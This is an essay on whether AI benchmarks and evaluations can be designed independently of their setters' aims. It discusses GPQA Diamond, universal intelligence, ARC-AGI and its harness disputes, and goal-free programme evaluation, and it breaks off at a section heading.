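# Can tests of AI systems be specified without reference to the aims of those who set them?

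## The parts of an AI test and where aims can enter

An evaluation of an AI system is a procedure that produces evidence about the system and a judgement based on that evidence. Many evaluations use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. AI companies publish benchmark scores when they release a new model, and other businesses look at the scores when choosing which model to use. Governments have started to rely on benchmarks too. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) notes that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk and so carry heavier obligations.

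Whoever sets an AI test has to decide what it measures, which tasks it contains, how to run it and what result is good enough. These people usually have aims of their own. A developer hopes to win customers, a regulator to prevent harm, and a deployer (an organisation that uses a model in a product or an office) to get a job done at an acceptable cost. One camp holds that testers can remove such aims from a test, or at least confine them to a purpose declared at the start. The other holds that aims affect the whole design. Even a very simple test involves enough decisions to illustrate the disagreement.

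### A science quiz in eight parts

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in chemistry, physics and biology, written at the level of a doctoral student. One question, reprinted in *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), describes two quantum states that last a billionth and a hundred-millionth of a second. The test-taker must choose which of four energy differences would let an observer tell them apart. Short-lived states have blurred energies, and the blur here is just under a millionth of an electronvolt, so only the largest option, a ten-thousandth of an electronvolt, is large enough. The test is no longer difficult for the best models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calls it "clearly saturated", and the archived results in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, which end on 1 September 2026, show a top score of 95.45%. It is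 still a good example because it is short and much studied.

Suppose three parties start from this quiz: a developer about to announce a model, a regulator deciding whether the model needs extra safeguards, and a company that wants to offer it to schools as a tutor. They could reasonably make different choices about every part of the test.

| Part | Developer | Regulator | Tutoring company |
|---|---|---|---|
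| Purpose | Show progress over rivals | Find out whether the model adds to a public danger | Find out whether pupils can rely on it |
| Construct (the property to measure) | Reasoning in general | Knowledge that helps someone cause harm | Correct answers at school level |
| Tasks | Hard questions that separate leading models | Questions on hazardous chemistry and biology | Questions from the syllabus |
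| Elicitation (prompts, tools, computing budget) | A standard prompt, so that scores compare | The best set-up a determined misuser could build | Whatever a pupil would type |
| Metric | Average accuracy | Best result in many attempts | How often a repeated question gets a wrong answer |
| Weighting | Every question counts equally | Dangerous topics count most | Subjects count as they do in the timetable |
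| Threshold | The nearest rival's score | The level at which misuse becomes easier | The error rate of a human tutor |
| Decision | What to announce | Whether to require safeguards | Whether to buy |

These choices are invented, but the history of GPQA Diamond contains real ones of the same kind. David Rein and colleagues built it for research on scalable oversight, meaning methods for checking answers that even experts struggle to verify. Developers then used it to advertise what their models could do. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted across 139 model releases in 2025, and GPQA Diamond was the second most popular.

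A developer that advertises a test score has to name what the test measures. In the talk *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, Reuel used the example of Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 4.5, which listed a GPQA score of 87% under "graduate level reasoning". A developer may ask whether the score captures that construct. One user may read it as a sign that the model can write a research paper, and another as a sign that it can help with high-school homework. Reuel doubted even the developer's reading, because the quiz consists of multiple-choice questions in three subjects and may not test reasoning at all. The label given to a test can also change. Only 53.7% of the announcements that Baack and colleagues examined presented LiveCodeBench, a programming test, as a test of programming, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Words like "intelligence" are attractive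 as labels because they praise a model as well as describe it, but this also makes them awkward constructs to test.

The questions still reflect their original purpose. Rein and colleagues wanted them to be "Google-proof" because an oversight experiment fails if the person checking the answer can look it up. A tutoring company would have no reason to reject a question because a search engine can answer it. The resulting questions were hard to answer by searching. Skilled non-experts with free use of the web and more than half an hour per question reached 34%, compared with 65% for people with doctorates in the field.

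Elicitation affects results on this quiz less than one might expect. Epoch AI compared four software libraries that run it. Each used its own instructions, and the default temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, ranged from 0 to 1. Varying both on one model produced average scores between 74% and 80%, a spread within the noise for 198 questions. The surrounding software matters much more on tests where a model works as an agent. Changing it shifted GPT-5's result on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, by up to 11%. Epoch AI's advice on which software to use depends on the tester's aim. A standard set-up is usually enough for comparing models, but assessing the frontier of capability requires the leading commercial products.

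Two metrics can rank the same models in opposite orders. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a researcher who gives a model 1,000 multiplications of three-digit numbers and scores it by either the share of exact answers or the average error. Suppose one model gets 900 exactly right and misses the rest by 50,000 each, while another misses every answer by one. The first has 90% accuracy and an average error of 5,000, while the second has 0% accuracy and an average error of one. An examiner would prefer the first, and someone estimating a budget would prefer the second.

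A plain average over questions gives more weight to subjects with more questions. GPQA Diamond is 47% chemistry, 43% physics and 10% biology, according to Baack and colleagues. If every question counts equally, a model that scores 90% in chemistry and physics but 50% in biology beats one that scores 80% in chemistry and physics and 95% in biology, by 86% to 81.5%. The first model loses by 76.7% to 85% if every subject counts equally. Neither scheme is a neutral default, and a regulator worried about engineered viruses would have grounds to reject both.

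Meincke and colleagues tested how the choice of threshold affects a model's result. They put each of the 198 questions to two OpenAI models from 2024 a hundred times, and counted a question as passed if the model got it right in all 100 attempts, in at least 90, or in at least 51. They match the first standard to uses that tolerate no error, the second to uses that tolerate roughly human error, and the third to systems that ask several times and take the majority answer. They then compared the share of questions passed with 25%, the score expected from random guessing. With the usual prompt, GPT-4o scored 21.7 percentage points above 25% on the majority standard, 11.1 points above it on the 90% standard, and 5.1 points above it on the strictest, a gap that chance could explain. They write that "the standard you choose will depend on your goals". The comparison with 25% is harsh on the model,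 since a guesser who had to be right a hundred times in a row would pass almost no questions, but this shows that the baseline is also something somebody had to choose.

People also use scores differently. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks in their work or decided against them. Academics counted a higher score than the previous method's as success in itself. People in product development and policy also asked whether better was good enough, and one policy researcher said that informing policy requires understanding absolute capabilities as well as relative ones. A low score could stop a release, but a high score was not enough to secure one. The interviews show that these attitudes exist, but the sample is small and mostly male, so it is weak evidence of how common they are.

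### Independence of wording, of design and of result

Calling a test neutral can mean at least three things. Independence of wording means the written test contains no reference to anyone's aims. Independence of design means someone could justify the tasks, metric, weights and threshold without appealing to anyone's aims. Independence of result means that, once the test is settled, the score does not depend on what the tester hopes to find.

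GPQA Diamond easily has independence of wording. The question about quantum states, for example, doesn't mention a developer, regulator or customer. But a reader can't learn anything about the test's design from this, because anyone can use an aim to pick the questions and then leave it out of the text, as Rein and colleagues' search-engine rule shows.

There is also fairly good evidence that a test's result does not depend on the aims of whoever runs it. Epoch AI took one leading model from each of eight developers and compared the published GPQA Diamond score with its own measurement. OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5 and Epoch AI measured 84.5%; for DeepSeek R1 the figures were 71.5% and 71.7%. None of the eight differences was statistically significant. Developers have a strong reason to want high scores and Epoch AI does not, so the agreement suggests that this motive did not greatly distort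 the published scores. However, the comparison covers only one benchmark, and it does not rule out small exaggerations because Epoch AI's own measurements have a standard error of two to three points.

Eight developers and an outside checker can agree on a score to the decimal point and still have no reason for making chemistry 47% of the quiz that doesn't depend on anyone's aims. Equally, showing that an aim shaped the design does not show that anybody distorted the result. A regulator with strong views about danger can build a test around those views and still find that the model is harmless. Nor would a perfectly justified design stop a tester from running the quiz ten times and publishing the best run.

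### The value-free ideal and the verdict

Philosophers of science have long argued over a similar question, and most of the recent argument concerns a version of the value-free ideal that Heather Douglas set out in 2009 in order to criticise it. In this version, the judgements scientists make when they evaluate and accept results should be "as free as humanly possible of all social and ethical values". Elliott explains in *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal* that this is a claim about how science ought to work, so examples of biased scientists do not refute it. The ideal also allows values that concern knowledge itself, such as explanatory power and scope.

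The ideal is much easier to defend because it lets scientists use their values to choose what to investigate, though not to decide whether a hypothesis is justified. Under the ideal, concern for public health can be the whole reason for studying whether a chemical causes cancer, but it should not influence the conclusion. Elliott reports that most philosophers who work on the topic now reject the ideal, partly because of inductive risk: scientists who accept or reject a claim on incomplete evidence may be wrong, and the harm done by each kind of error seems relevant to how much evidence they should demand.

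The concession is harder to maintain for AI evaluations. Salaudeen and colleagues separate measurement from evaluation. Reporting that a system solved 15 of 20 olympiad problems is measurement. Concluding from this that it is proficient at competition algebra is evaluation, and deciding to use it goes a step further. Researchers can stop at measurement, but an evaluation that ends in a verdict depends on an aim, because "good enough" means "good enough for something". The aim in the cancer study only helps choose the question, whereas the aim in such an evaluation is also part of the answer.

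Limiting a test to measurement and leaving the verdict to others only partly helps a defender of the ideal, because testers must choose tasks and weights before they measure anything. Elliott describes the same difficulty in climate science, where modellers who want the best forecast of local rainfall may have to give up some accuracy on global temperature, and the data cannot determine which they should prefer.

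A better defence is that "If you want A, use test T" is a factual claim, where A is an aim and T is a test. Its truth depends on whether T supplies the information that someone pursuing A needs, and people can check this without sharing A. For example, a teacher who opposes chatbots in classrooms can still agree that questions from the syllabus predict a chatbot's value as a tutor better than GPQA Diamond does. This defence gives up strict independence of design, because the case for T still depends on A, but people with opposed aims can accept the same claim on the same evidence.

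Meincke and colleagues' results fit this form well. They tested each model with four prompts and three pass standards, which makes twelve combinations, and GPT-4o scored significantly above 25% in five of them. Each of the twelve findings is a fact about one prompt and one standard, and a reader can pick the one that matches their task. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) starts from the view that evaluation should serve users' goals, and it arrives at a similar format, with results given for each combination of user, goal and context, not averaged across different kinds of user.

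Elliott objects that conditions do not remove the choice of what to report. An economist can state which definition of gross domestic product a figure relies on, but publishing that figure instead of the United Nations' Human Development Index is still a decision about what matters. With AI tests, the possible results multiply quickly. Three ways of weighting the subjects would turn Meincke and colleagues' twelve results per model into thirty-six, for one short quiz, and a launch announcement or a statute has room for one or two. The defender can answer that selecting a result is just another way of choosing a question, which the concession allows. That seems right when a known party has a definite aim, as the tutoring company does. It is less convincing when one published number has to serve readers who want different things, because whoever picks the number also picks an aim for them. The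 conditional also has to be true, and whether T serves A is often the least examined part of it, as Reuel's doubts about "graduate level reasoning" suggest.

### Six traditions of testing

This trouble would be much smaller if evaluators always stated their aims. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) annotates more than 125 papers by their goals, methods and the people involved, and sorts them into six paradigms that roughly match three motives.

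Some evaluators want to compare systems. Benchmarking, which uses fixed tasks and average scores, accounts for 57% of the papers. Studies of real-world impact, which often compare people working with and without AI, account for 3.2%. Other evaluators want assurance that a system is safe. Those working in the paradigm that Burden and colleagues call "evals" (10%) look for harmful behaviour, often by having people try to provoke it. Those working in a tradition from software engineering (7.9%) seek guarantees or bounds on how a system behaves. Both groups tend to report extreme cases instead of averages. The remaining evaluators want to understand why systems behave as they do. They either estimate underlying abilities from test results (12%) or test particular hypotheses about how a system reaches its answers (14%).

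Burden and colleagues also group evaluators by motive. Researchers seek scientific insight, deployers care about commercial viability, customer satisfaction and competitive advantage, and regulators want guarantees and information about safety, ethics, risks to society and legal compliance. A company employee who runs a test out of scientific curiosity counts as a researcher, so the link between group and objective holds partly by definition. The percentages describe a sample that Burden and colleagues picked for variety, with an emphasis on recent work, rather than the whole field. The link between motive and method is more informative. People who compare systems mostly average results, while people who seek assurance mostly look for the worst case. This finding describes how evaluators work in practice, and a defender of aim-free design could reply that they might work differently.

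Using the same term for different kinds of test hides these differences. Burden and colleagues observe that developers and regulators use "capability evaluations" to mean tests of whether a system is safe to deploy, while organisations adopting AI use the phrase to mean tests of whether it can take over particular tasks. The EU's AI Act is similarly ambiguous, since "evaluation" in Article 51 means measuring how capable a model is and in Article 55 means identifying the risks it poses.

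## Defining machine intelligence without a use in mind: universal intelligence and ARC-AGI

In 2007 the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence that would apply to any system, including people, dogs, flies and chatbots. It can't be tailored to a developer's product launch or a regulator's concerns, because it isn't designed for a particular use. If a test can be designed without reference to anyone's aims, it should be possible with a measure this general.

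Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, summarized expert definitions of human intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then looked for a mathematical version. They were not satisfied with ordinary intelligence tests, because whoever writes such a test decides which problems it contains and how much each one counts, and those decisions reflect the writer's culture and values. They based their own measure on the theory of computation. All the models of computation proposed so far can compute the same things, so Legg and Hutter regarded computation as a fundamental property, independent of culture. They described their measure as objective and "in no way anthropocentric".

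### How the measure works

The measure treats every task as an exchange between an agent and an environment. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins and pays the agent for guessing how many will land heads. The best guess with fair coins is always one, but an intelligent agent would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess. Almost any game, puzzle or exam fits this pattern. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

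$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here μ is a single environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is agent π's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a trillion random binary digits have no description much shorter than themselves. The programs run on an abstract computer called the reference machine, which somebody has to choose. The environment's weight is 2 to the power −K(μ), so it halves with every extra bit of program length. An environment with a ten-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a twenty-bit program has a weight of about one in a million.

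IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward does better. Nobody can calculate either score exactly, because no algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity. Legg and Hutter accepted this and presented the formula as a definition, which practical tests could approximate by running an agent in a large sample of simulated environments.

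Legg and Hutter also tried to remove choices from their measure. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another explores for 80 turns at 0.2 per turn and then earns 1.0. After 100 turns the first leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns the second leads by 936 to about 900. Which agent is better depends on how much early reward matters compared with late reward. The usual solution is a discount rate, but Legg and Hutter wanted "a single definition of machine intelligence" with no adjustable setting. They therefore required every environment to limit its total payout to 1, so each environment has its own balance between early and late rewards. The choice remains, however, because the environments with the most weight determine how much the measure rewards patience.

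### Why a ranking needs weights

Some critics argued that universal intelligence was impossible because of the no-free-lunch theorems, which are associated with David Wolpert. Roughly, all learning methods do equally well if every possible problem counts equally. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose a learner has tried six kinds, found none tasty, and must predict whether the other two are. Each may be tasty (T) or not (N), so there are four possible truths. The table shows how many of the two bowls each prediction gets right.

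| Prediction | Truth is TT | Truth is TN | Truth is NT | Truth is NN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TT | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| TN | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| NT | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| NN | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Every predictor is right half the time on average. A learner who expects the pattern to continue (NN) does no better than one who expects it to reverse (TT), because weighting the four truths equally means assuming that the first six bowls provide no evidence about the others.

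The No Free Lunch theorems imply that sensible methods do no better than absurd ones across all possible problems. Cross-validation, for example, is the standard practice of holding back some data, trying several methods on it and keeping the method that predicts it best. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, points out that keeping the worst method would succeed just as often across that full set of problems. He argues that anyone who prefers cross-validation is relying on some assumption about which problems the world contains, though he does not claim that all problems are equally likely.

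Legg and Hutter replied that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because they don't weight all environments equally. They couldn't have done so anyway, since equal weights on infinitely many environments can't add up to one. The reply is correct, but it means that the ranking comes from the weights. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think Wolpert has given no good reason to weight problems equally, so they reject the conclusion that all learning methods are equivalent. They accept the weaker conclusion that any method that works from data alone will fail in some situation where another method would succeed. If every agent does worse than some other agent in some environment, whoever ranks the agents still has to decide which failures matter most.

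Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one. Ranking agents by this criterion would avoid weighting the environments, but it would place no agent above any other. If one agent did beat another in this way, the two would have to act differently at some point. But there is a computable environment in which the second agent's action at that point earns full reward forever and the first agent's action earns nothing. A ranking of general agents therefore needs some weighting of problems, just as an average over a finite set of questions does.

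### The choice of reference machine

Legg and Hutter's weights depend on program length, which depends on the reference machine. An environment that takes 50 bits to describe on one machine might take 30 on another with a convenient built-in command. Each machine can run a translator for the other, so complexities on the two machines never differ by more than the length of a translator. This makes the choice of machine fairly harmless for some purposes, such as bounding the number of mistakes in a prediction task. But in the formula for universal intelligence, complexity is an exponent, so a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

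Legg and Hutter admitted that a different machine could change the relative intelligence of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter found that some choices of weights could put AIXI, the theoretical agent that is most intelligent on this measure, near the bottom.

Leike and Hutter define an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. They give this environment 99% of the total weight, and all environments share the remaining 1% in their old proportions. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. The limit on differences between machines still holds, because every environment keeps at least a hundredth of its former weight. Leike and Hutter also proved that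 any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the weights are chosen to suit it. They concluded that the measure, which Hutter had co-invented, is "entirely subjective".

"Entirely subjective" is a bit strong, because Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, and nobody would pick one by accident. The ranking might be fairly stable if people could agree on what makes a machine natural, but Leike and Hutter found no satisfactory way to settle this. Markus Müller had tried rating machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the calculation has no stable solution. Another idea is to require a short translator to and from some trusted machine, but this only moves the choice to the trusted machine. Choosing by coin toss would serve nobody's aims, but it would give no justification for the choice, which independence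 of design requires.

### Is a preference for simplicity an aim?

Even if everyone agreed on a machine, the measure would still favour simple environments very strongly. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those with 100 bits or fewer.

Legg and Hutter defend this preference as a principle of good reasoning. An agent that has seen only part of its environment has to guess the rest, and many guesses fit the same evidence. Most people expect the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 to continue with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k runs from 1 to 4, but its next value is 58. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct because it follows from the simpler rule. On this view, anyone who wants true beliefs should prefer simple explanations, whatever else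 they want, and the value-free ideal allows preferences of this kind. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues on empirical grounds that real-world problems share a lot of structure, and that the highly complex data that make up most of the cases in the no-free-lunch theorems are extremely rare in practice.

Wolpert replies that researchers who use Kolmogorov complexity to escape his theorems have assumed a particular prior, meaning the probabilities assigned before any evidence comes in. Other priors are possible. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) suggests replacing Legg and Hutter's weights with the Speed Prior, which favours environments that a computer can simulate quickly. An environment with a tiny program that takes a billion years to run would count heavily under the original weights but hardly at all under the Speed Prior. Legg and Hutter themselves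 mention the Speed Prior as a way to make a practical test possible.

One could also argue that the preference is an aim. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), the weights are meant to "encourage agents to apply Occam's Razor", the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Legg and Hutter wrote that their goal was "to build powerful and flexible machines". These remarks are weak evidence, though, since people can have practical motives for adopting a principle that they could also justify on other grounds.

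A better argument starts from the fact that a weight in a test can express both how likely an agent is to meet an environment and how much success there matters. The defence of simplicity as good reasoning covers only likelihood. The formula caps the total reward from every environment at 1, so two equally complex environments count equally even if one resembles a parlour game and the other a hospital ward. No fact about simplicity justifies treating them as equally important. A preference for simple explanations can therefore be a purely epistemic assumption, but using it to decide how much each success matters comes close to having an aim.

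Universal intelligence can still be useful to people who disagree about this. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many learning methods take two inputs, the data and a model containing the user's assumptions, and that a method can be justified relative to the model. Scores on Legg and Hutter's measure are likewise facts relative to a chosen machine and set of weights, like the conditional findings about GPQA Diamond.

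### Chollet's alternative: skill relative to knowledge and experience

The AI researcher François Chollet used human beings as the reference instead of an abstract machine. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience and priors (what it knows at the start) into skill at tasks it has not met before. If two programs play chess equally well, but one needed ten million practice games and the other needed fifty, Chollet would call the second far more intelligent, provided nobody had built chess knowledge into it. Fast learners also score higher on Legg and Hutter's measure, because slow learners miss rewards, but that measure makes no deduction for what an agent knew at the start.

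The two definitions also differ on efficiency. Legg and Hutter thought that efficient use of computing power should not be part of a definition of intelligence. They argued that we wouldn't call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Efficiency is central to Chollet's definition, although he is mainly concerned with how much experience a system needs. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, praises the definition but questions whether it captures the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence.

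A test based on Chollet's definition has to control for priors and experience, because otherwise a high score may only show that the system had the answers in advance. Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI-1), assumes only Core Knowledge, a set of basic notions that he takes to be innate in humans. These include the ideas that objects persist and that shapes have an inside and an outside. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid.

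Chollet is open about this choice of reference, arguing in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that general AI should be compared with human intelligence and should start from similar knowledge. That makes sense for someone who wants to know whether machines can learn new tasks as people do, but someone building a system to read genomes would have no reason to prefer tasks that suit human perception. Even people who share Chollet's interest may doubt ARC-AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

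### From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, now runs the tests. The winner of the first ARC-AGI-1 competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. By 2024 the best competition score was 53.5%. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with harder tasks of the same kind, which take people about 300 seconds each, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the best competition entry reached 24% in 2025 and 91.25% in 2026.

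Under Chollet's definition, it matters how much practice the models had before they reached such scores. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report, describes a test of Google's Gemini 3. ARC-AGI represents colours as numbers. The prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or explain the code, yet the model's reasoning matched numbers to the correct colours. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the model had been trained on plenty of ARC-AGI data. It believes that leading models have been trained on large numbers of similar puzzles, by accident or on purpose. If so, their scores partly measure experience, which the test was supposed to control for.

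ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has a few keys and a pointer. There are no instructions, so the player has to discover what the keys do and what counts as winning. To keep the games distinct, the designers used a check that resembles Kolmogorov complexity. They treated two games as too similar if they found a single program that could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

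The foundation states that humans can solve 100% of the games. It tried each game on ten members of the public and considered only games that at least two of the ten finished. This shows that some people can solve each game, but a typical person might well fail many.

An AI agent's score depends on how many actions it takes. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and uses a number near the middle, such as the third of five, as the baseline. It divides the baseline by the agent's number of actions and squares the result, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% of the credit. The ratio can't exceed 1.15, which stops an agent that finds a shortcut from earning a large bonus. Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the first makes up one fifteenth of the game's score and the last five fifteenths. The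 final score is the average over all games.

These rules make a large difference to the score. Suppose an agent matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth. It scores 47%. Without the squaring it would score 53%, and with squaring but equal weights for all levels it would score 65%. A simple count of completed levels would give 80%.

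The foundation has reasons for each rule. Squaring separates near-human play from blind trial and error, for instance, and the low weight of early levels limits the effect of luck. But the foundation calls its decision to reduce data, time, computing power and risk to a count of actions "opinionated". This rule doesn't penalize thinking, however long it takes. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) compared the cost and performance of ARC systems and found efficiency gaps of more than a thousandfold between systems with similar accuracy. The foundation reports costs on a separate axis of its leaderboard, so readers can decide how much they matter.

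Some of the rules changed within weeks. At the March launch, the baseline was the second-best of ten players and there was no credit for beating it, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The April version of the technical report has the middle-ranked baseline and the 1.15 limit. Among the leading models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest score in March, at 0.37%, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the highest in April, at 0.50%. With scores this low, one or two levels could reverse the order, so the new rules may not have caused the change.

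The foundation's aims are clearest in its choice of tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". The foundation wants to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, and it releases a new version as AI improves. This is a good way to find out what AI still lacks. But the foundation also wants its official leaderboard to help the public judge how close AI is to human-level general intelligence, and a test that leaves out what AI already does well will make AI look further from that level than it is.

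### Why GPT-6.2 Astra has two scores

In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard set-up it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The difference was in the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and determines what the model keeps from one move to the next.

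According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, a model using the Standard harness carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse its earlier work. This matters because the games have no instructions, and a player has to build up a theory of the rules over many moves. A model that loses part of its theory may need extra moves to recover it, and the squared penalty for those moves sharply lowers its score. A player that finished every level with 19% more actions than the baseline would score about 70%, so GPT-6.2 Astra's lower score doesn't necessarily mean that it failed three games in ten.

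ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, gives more detail on the previous model. With the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. With the Provider Adapter, it stayed between 98.4% and 99.9% over the same range. The best adapter run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none. More reasoning seems to have partly made up for poor memory, and to have made little difference once memory was good.

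The foundation did not originally plan to allow this. In its April report, it ruled out harnesses on the official leaderboard and gave every model the same short prompt. It had evidence that hand-built harnesses were misleading. One raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The foundation also saw the 97.1% as proof that models can read the grids well enough, although *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, governs the scores. The harness results concern strategies written for particular games, so they don't count against a memory setting that works for any task.

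OpenAI made that case in July, when its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in a set-up that discarded the model's reasoning after every action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model reached 38.3% when OpenAI kept its reasoning and condensed old context. Chollet accepted such general settings as long as the developer hadn't created them for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer could use them. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when developers use different settings, but found it acceptable if they clearly report the settings and costs.

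The Standard harness measures how well each model plays when all have the same limited means of remembering, which suits a researcher who wants to trace differences in scores to the models themselves. The Provider Adapter measures how well a developer's system plays with the settings available to its customers, which is more useful to a company choosing a system. It is arguably also the fairer comparison with people, who don't forget their reasoning after each move. Still, identical conditions can favour one developer. Part of the dispute in July was whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered.

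Comparing scores from different set-ups causes confusion. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 99.9%, and many reports compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as if the new model were almost thirteen times better. The Next Web, which had made the comparison itself, later pointed out that the 99.9% came from the Provider Adapter and the 7.8% from the Standard harness.

In the foundation's public competition, entrants may build systems especially for ARC-AGI-3, but these must run offline on a single graphics processor within nine hours. Faisal reports that a team called Tufa Labs won in 2026 with 72.56%. That is slightly higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%, but the competition has its own set of hidden games and allows specialised strategies that the official leaderboard tries to exclude. Tufa Labs' score shows that a fairly cheap system can learn to play games of this kind well, but it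 is no evidence that the system could do anything else.

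## Goal-free evaluation: hiding a programme's goals from the evaluator

Legg and Hutter tried to keep particular aims out of their measure by making it completely general. In 1972 Michael Scriven, a philosopher and evaluator, proposed a more practical approach, which he called goal-free evaluation. He suggested that anyone who evaluates a summer school or a job-training scheme should avoid learning what its organisers want to achieve, and should instead find out what the programme does to people and judge that.

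Scriven's idea of goal-free evaluation came from consumer magazines. *Scriven's Goal-Free Evaluation* (Youker, 2024) explains that *Consumer Reports* testers don't ask manufacturers about their aims. They set their own criteria and standards, try out the product and report how well it did. This is normal for product tests, but most evaluators of social programmes measured success by the programme's own goals, and several later said that the profession greeted Scriven's proposal with "stunned disbelief".

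### Why not judge a programme by its goals?

In *The Unruly Logic of Evaluation*, Scriven describes the evaluation method that most social-science textbooks taught in the mid-twentieth century. The evaluator lists the programme's goals, translates them into observable behaviour, finds or writes tests of that behaviour, and tests the participants. The evaluator then judges the programme a success or a failure by whether the participants meet the goals.

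Suppose a reading course aims to get 80% of its pupils through a reading test. Judged by that goal, the course succeeds if 85% pass, even if nearly all the pupils could read before they enrolled. It fails if 60% pass, even if no other course has got more than 30% of such pupils through. Scriven points out that a programme may meet or miss a goal only because the goal was too low or too high. A goal can also be immoral, or irrelevant to the people the programme serves. Judging a programme by its goals also ignores side effects and whether something cheaper would have worked as well.

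He thinks it caught on because the managers and planners who paid for early evaluations mostly wanted to know whether they had met their goals. Managers can also use goals to limit what an evaluator looks at. In a conversation recounted on AEA365, the American Evaluation Association's blog, an administrator asks an evaluator not to examine one area. The administrator agrees that poor results there would harm the programme, but says the funders don't pay for work in that area, so the programme isn't trying to do anything about it.

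*Evaluation Focus Options* (Patton, 2008) lists the reasons Scriven gave in 1972 for hiding the goals. Scriven argued that an evaluator who knows them may overlook other outcomes, or belittle an important one by calling it a "side effect". He also thought that knowing the goals gives evaluators tunnel vision, and that not knowing them helps evaluators stay independent.

### How a goal-free evaluation works

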